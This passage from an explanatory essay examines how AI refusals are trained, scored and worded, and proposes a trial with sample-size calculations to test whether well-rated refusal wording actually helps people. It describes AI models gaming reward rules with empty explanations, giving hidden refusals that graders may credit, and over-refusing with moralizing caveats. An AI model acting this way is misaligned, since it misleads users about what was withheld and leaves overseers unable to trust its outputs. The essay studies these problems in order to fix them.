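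Human ratings taught wording better than rules did, at least in medium-sized models. After training on ratings, about 94% of responses to requests calling for a firm refusal had the ideal style, compared with 77% after training on rules. But these raters had detailed instructions describing a perfect refusal, so they were mostly applying the researchers' rules. Without precise instructions, raters fall back on their own assumptions. In one experiment, some favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which wouldn't have helped people in other countries.

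This method still depends on taste, first in the choice of rules. For most harmful requests, the ideal was a short apology and a statement of inability, with nothing further. That is close to the bare refusal, and the plain refusal would probably have lost marks for its length. Taste also affects the ordinary reward model's score, which is still part of the total, so if no rule covers condolences, people's liking for them still counts.

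Rules could also protect honesty. A rule requiring responses to state when they are withholding something would lower the reward for hidden refusals, much as the agreement penalty does for flattery, but only if the grader applied it correctly. On examples the researchers labelled by hand, the largest grader was right about 94% of the time and the smallest about 44%.

A model can also satisfy a rule without serving its purpose, for example by giving an empty explanation when the rule requires reasons. *RUBAS* (2026), which scores AI agents against written safety criteria, guards against a similar shortcut by deducting 0.6 from the reward when a model leaves its reasoning blank. Without this penalty, the model might drop its reasoning to meet the criteria more easily.

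### Scoring safety and helpfulness together

OpenAI later moved to safe-completion training, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. It first trains the model on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without the dangerous details, and a polite refusal with a brief reason and an alternative. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response by

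reward = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose instructions for bypassing the father's passcode score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Their reward is 0. If the plain refusal scores 0.6 and 1, it earns 0.6, while a bare refusal that scores 0.1 and 1 earns only 0.1. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, a response can't make up for serious danger by being very useful.

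The helpfulness score counts both direct answers and indirect help, which means supporting the person's underlying goals and well-being through relevant alternatives and "transparent, well-reasoned refusals". By this definition, the plain refusal should score higher than the sympathetic one because it directs the man to the phone's maker.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one of which used safe completion, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about as safe as the other model on the rest. On malicious requests, its safe responses scored more than one point higher for helpfulness than the other model's, on a four-point scale.

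Part of that rise comes from the scale. A response of no value, such as a hard refusal, scores 1; one that adds safety education scores 2; and one that offers concrete alternatives scores 3. A model that learns to add safety education or alternatives to its refusals will score higher whether or not anyone uses them.

Outside reviewers also compared the two models' responses to 2,000 prompts. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, and judged 90% of its responses safe, against 87% for the other model. But they were judging answers to other people's requests, so they couldn't report whether an alternative the model offered had worked.

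The method may also reward hidden refusals. Under the four-point scale, a response that partly addresses the request gets a 3, the same as an open refusal with a good alternative. The definition of indirect help favours transparency, but a grader that mistakes a vague response for a partial answer would still give it credit. In the example Yuan and colleagues give, GPT‑5 does begin by stating which details it won't provide. A developer could require this by setting the reward to zero whenever a response withholds something without saying so.

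Safe completion remains part of OpenAI's approach. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company mainly measures whether responses and actions comply with its safety policies, and separate tests suggest that the model refuses fewer harmless requests and adds fewer judgmental caveats. These all measure the model's behaviour, so a refusal could do well on them without helping anyone.

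### Newer ways to shape a refusal

*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) changes refusals without retraining the model, by adjusting its internal activity along two directions while it writes. The first direction is the average difference in activity between harmful requests that the model refuses and harmful requests that it answers. The second is the difference in activity between when the model is told to refuse with a reason and an alternative and when it is told to refuse in one short sentence. As the response gets longer, the push towards refusing weakens and the push towards explaining grows. A quarter of the way to the maximum length, the first has halved and the second has risen by half.

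The aim is a response that refuses openly and then helps, roughly the same order as the plain refusal. The method uses no user ratings, but the researchers' taste still influences it through the instructions that define a good refusal. GPT‑4o checks whether each response refuses, offers an alternative and avoids unsafe content. A response that refers the user to a nonexistent support service could pass all three checks.

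*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) describes an attempt to reduce mistaken refusals in a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. When a request is harmful, training rewards the reasoning for exploring harmful possibilities and separately rewards the final answer for being safe. The researchers expect that a model that has considered the harmful reading of a request will better recognise when a harmless reading is correct. On a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless requests, the model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for one whose training rewarded only safe answers.

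For harmless requests, the reward combines the verdict of an AI judge, GPT‑5‑mini, with the score of a Skywork reward model, so preferences learned from human comparisons still count. The judge's instructions include a five-point scale of refusal severity, on which moralizing or scolding earns a 5, the worst mark. A 2 covers both a response that omits key details and one that declines the exact request but offers a useful alternative. The scale would therefore discourage lectures but may not distinguish a hidden refusal from a plain one. That matters less for harmless requests, which the model should answer, but a developer shouldn't reuse the scale for requests it should decline.

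Some methods leave more of the choice to an AI judge's preferences. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge compares whole attempts by a model that uses software tools, and can favour an early refusal over one that comes after several unsafe steps. Training also penalises turns longer than 400 tokens (word fragments), which would discourage padded refusals but also long explanations that someone needed.

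### Are raters' preferences stable?

Developers who use any of these methods will probably still want people's opinions, if only to choose between two honest refusals. Those opinions may not be stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up a preference on the spot, or give an answer because the task requires one. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

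This doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right. A rater can be consistently wrong, and one who wavers over a hard case may have understood it better.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking whether people give the same answer when they see an item again later, in equivalent words or in a different order. A developer could show raters the same pair of refusals a week apart and swap which one comes first. If the preference disappears, it is a poor basis for training.

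These checks won't catch raters who interpret the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean comforting and reliably choose the sympathetic refusal, while another takes it to mean useful and reliably chooses the plain one. They also won't catch a mistake that raters share, such as not noticing that the hidden refusal is a refusal. More specific questions would help, such as "What will you do next?" or "Did you get everything you asked for?"

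Developers could also help test Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's proposal that strain biases raters. Public datasets usually lack records of raters' workload, breaks and what they had seen before, but a developer could easily keep these records.

A developer could use raters more safely by having them judge only tone, showing them only pairs of refusals that withhold the same thing, give the same true reason and point to the same source of help. The reward model would then have no examples in which a hidden refusal was preferred to an open one. It could still score a hidden refusal too highly if one came up during training, so the developer would also need a rule against hidden refusals.

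### A trial of refusal wording

A trial could show whether better-rated wording helps. For each request, researchers would fix what the model will withhold, the true reason for refusing and any safe alternative before choosing the wording. Reviewers who can't see the wording would judge whether each refusal is justified or mistaken, and cases they disagree on should form a third group.

Researchers would then randomly assign each person one version of the wording. The two versions might differ only in whether they include condolences, an apology or a moral judgement. Researchers could also vary hedges, expressions of goodwill and explanations that come before the refusal, all of which Li and colleagues list from research on how people refuse each other. Each person should get the same version throughout the conversation, because someone who rephrases a request and gets the other version has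 received both treatments.

*Beyond Compliance*, the study of creative writers, is a small precedent for testing refusal wording. It varied tone, explanation, and whether the model asked why the writer wanted help before refusing. The study had too few writers to estimate the effect of a wording, but its researchers could learn why people reacted differently.

The trial would need four kinds of measurement.

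| What to measure | When | How |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Immediately | A rating of the response |
| Understanding | After the rating | "Did the model hold anything back? Why?" |
| Next step | Over the following hours or days | Whether the person rephrases, gives up, or contacts the suggested service |
| Outcome and later rating | After a few weeks | Whether the person safely got what they needed, and a new rating once they know what help was available |

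The question about understanding could distort the next measurement, because asking the man whether the model withheld anything might lead him to realise that it did and look elsewhere. Researchers could ask only a random fraction of participants this question and study the later behaviour of the rest.

Researchers would need to tell people what help was available before asking for the later rating, just as shoppers in RLHS learned whether their product was suitable before rating the service again.

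The experiment by Zheng and colleagues did not compare general information alone with the same information plus an admission that it omits the specifics. Because only the admission would differ, this comparison would show whether openness itself lowers approval. One group would receive a hidden refusal, so researchers should run the test only with volunteers, on tasks where a delay does no harm, and tell them about the refusal afterwards.

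Researchers should analyse justified and mistaken refusals separately, because opposite effects can cancel out when the two are combined. Suppose a warmer wording raises the share of people who find safe help by 5 percentage points after justified refusals, because more people stay to read the alternative. After mistaken refusals, it lowers that share by 5 points, because fewer people object. If the two kinds of refusal are equally common, the overall effect is zero.

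### Why small studies mislead

A trial large enough to compare ratings will usually be too small to compare outcomes. Researchers often aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. This means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. For ratings that differ by d standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is about

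n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

and for outcomes that occur in proportions p₁ and p₂ of people, it is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table applies these formulas, with small adjustments for the third and fourth rows.

| What the trial should be able to do | People per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a rating difference of 0.3 standard deviations | 175 |
| Detect a rise in safe help from 30% to 35% | 1,370 |
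| Detect that the same rise occurs after mistaken refusals but not justified ones | 2,700 in each of four groups |
| Rule out a fall in safe help of more than 2 points from 30%, if the true change is zero | 8,200 |
| Detect a fall in a rare harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 | 470,000 |

If a trial had 175 people per group and the new wording really did raise safe help from 30% to 35%, the trial would detect the better ratings four times out of five but the better outcomes only about one time in six. It would most likely find that people preferred the new wording, with no significant difference in outcomes.

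That second finding would be very weak evidence of no effect. Even if the two groups had identical outcomes, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 10. A developer could easily mistake the finding for reassurance that the wording does no harm.

Small trials also exaggerate the effects they do find. With 175 people per group, a difference in outcomes has to reach about 10 points to be statistically significant, which is twice the real effect in this example. If researchers publish only the significant results, readers will think wording matters far more than it does.

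If half the participants don't answer the follow-up, the trial must enrol 2,740 people per group to end with 1,370. Enrolling more people won't remove the bias that arises if wording affects who answers. Suppose 30% of people find help under either wording. Half of everyone given the old wording replies, whether or not they found help. Among those given the new wording, 60% of people who found help reply, but only 45% of those who didn't. The overall response rates are almost identical, yet the new wording appears to raise success from 30% to 36%.

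### Costs, privacy and hidden outcomes

A large developer could collect thousands of refusals quickly, but following up with the people who were refused would be expensive, because someone has to contact them, check what happened and judge whether the refusal was right. Universities would also struggle to find enough people with real requests that a model declines.

Developers can reduce the cost by testing wording on the kinds of cases where mistakes are most likely. When OpenAI released GPT‑5.3 Instant, it tested accuracy partly on anonymised conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. A similar collection of disputed refusals would be useful, but it would contain few refusals that soothed people into giving up and few hidden ones, since people rarely complain about what they haven't noticed.

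Privacy limits the trial more than money does. Refused requests may concern suicide, illness or crime, and linking them to later events in a person's life would create a sensitive record. Researchers should ask for consent and, where possible, keep only the type of request, the assigned wording and the outcome, instead of the full conversation. A follow-up message can expose someone who shares a phone or an email account. It is safer to ask about the outcome the next time the person opens the chatbot, but this misses everyone who never returns.

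Asking for consent also changes who takes part. A thief is unlikely to volunteer for a study of what he did after a refusal, and someone who was in distress may not want to be reminded of it. Results from volunteers might then apply best to people who were coping anyway.

Even with consent, the developer can't see some outcomes. If the man stops writing, he may have reached the phone's maker, switched to another company's model or given up, and the chat log looks the same in each case. Harm to other people is even harder to trace, because the owner of a stolen phone doesn't know which chatbot the thief consulted. For malicious requests, researchers may only be able to test whether the person eventually gets the dangerous information from the same model.

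Researchers could observe more by borrowing the idea of the standardized patient. They could give volunteers a locked test phone, a set of photographs to recover and a working support service, and pay them if they succeed. Each volunteer would ask a chatbot for help and receive a refusal in one of several wordings. The researchers would know who contacted the service, how long it took and who gave up. Payment doesn't motivate people the way grief does, so the trial might underestimate how much sympathy matters to a bereaved person. It would still measure whether people who liked their refusal were more likely to recover the photographs.
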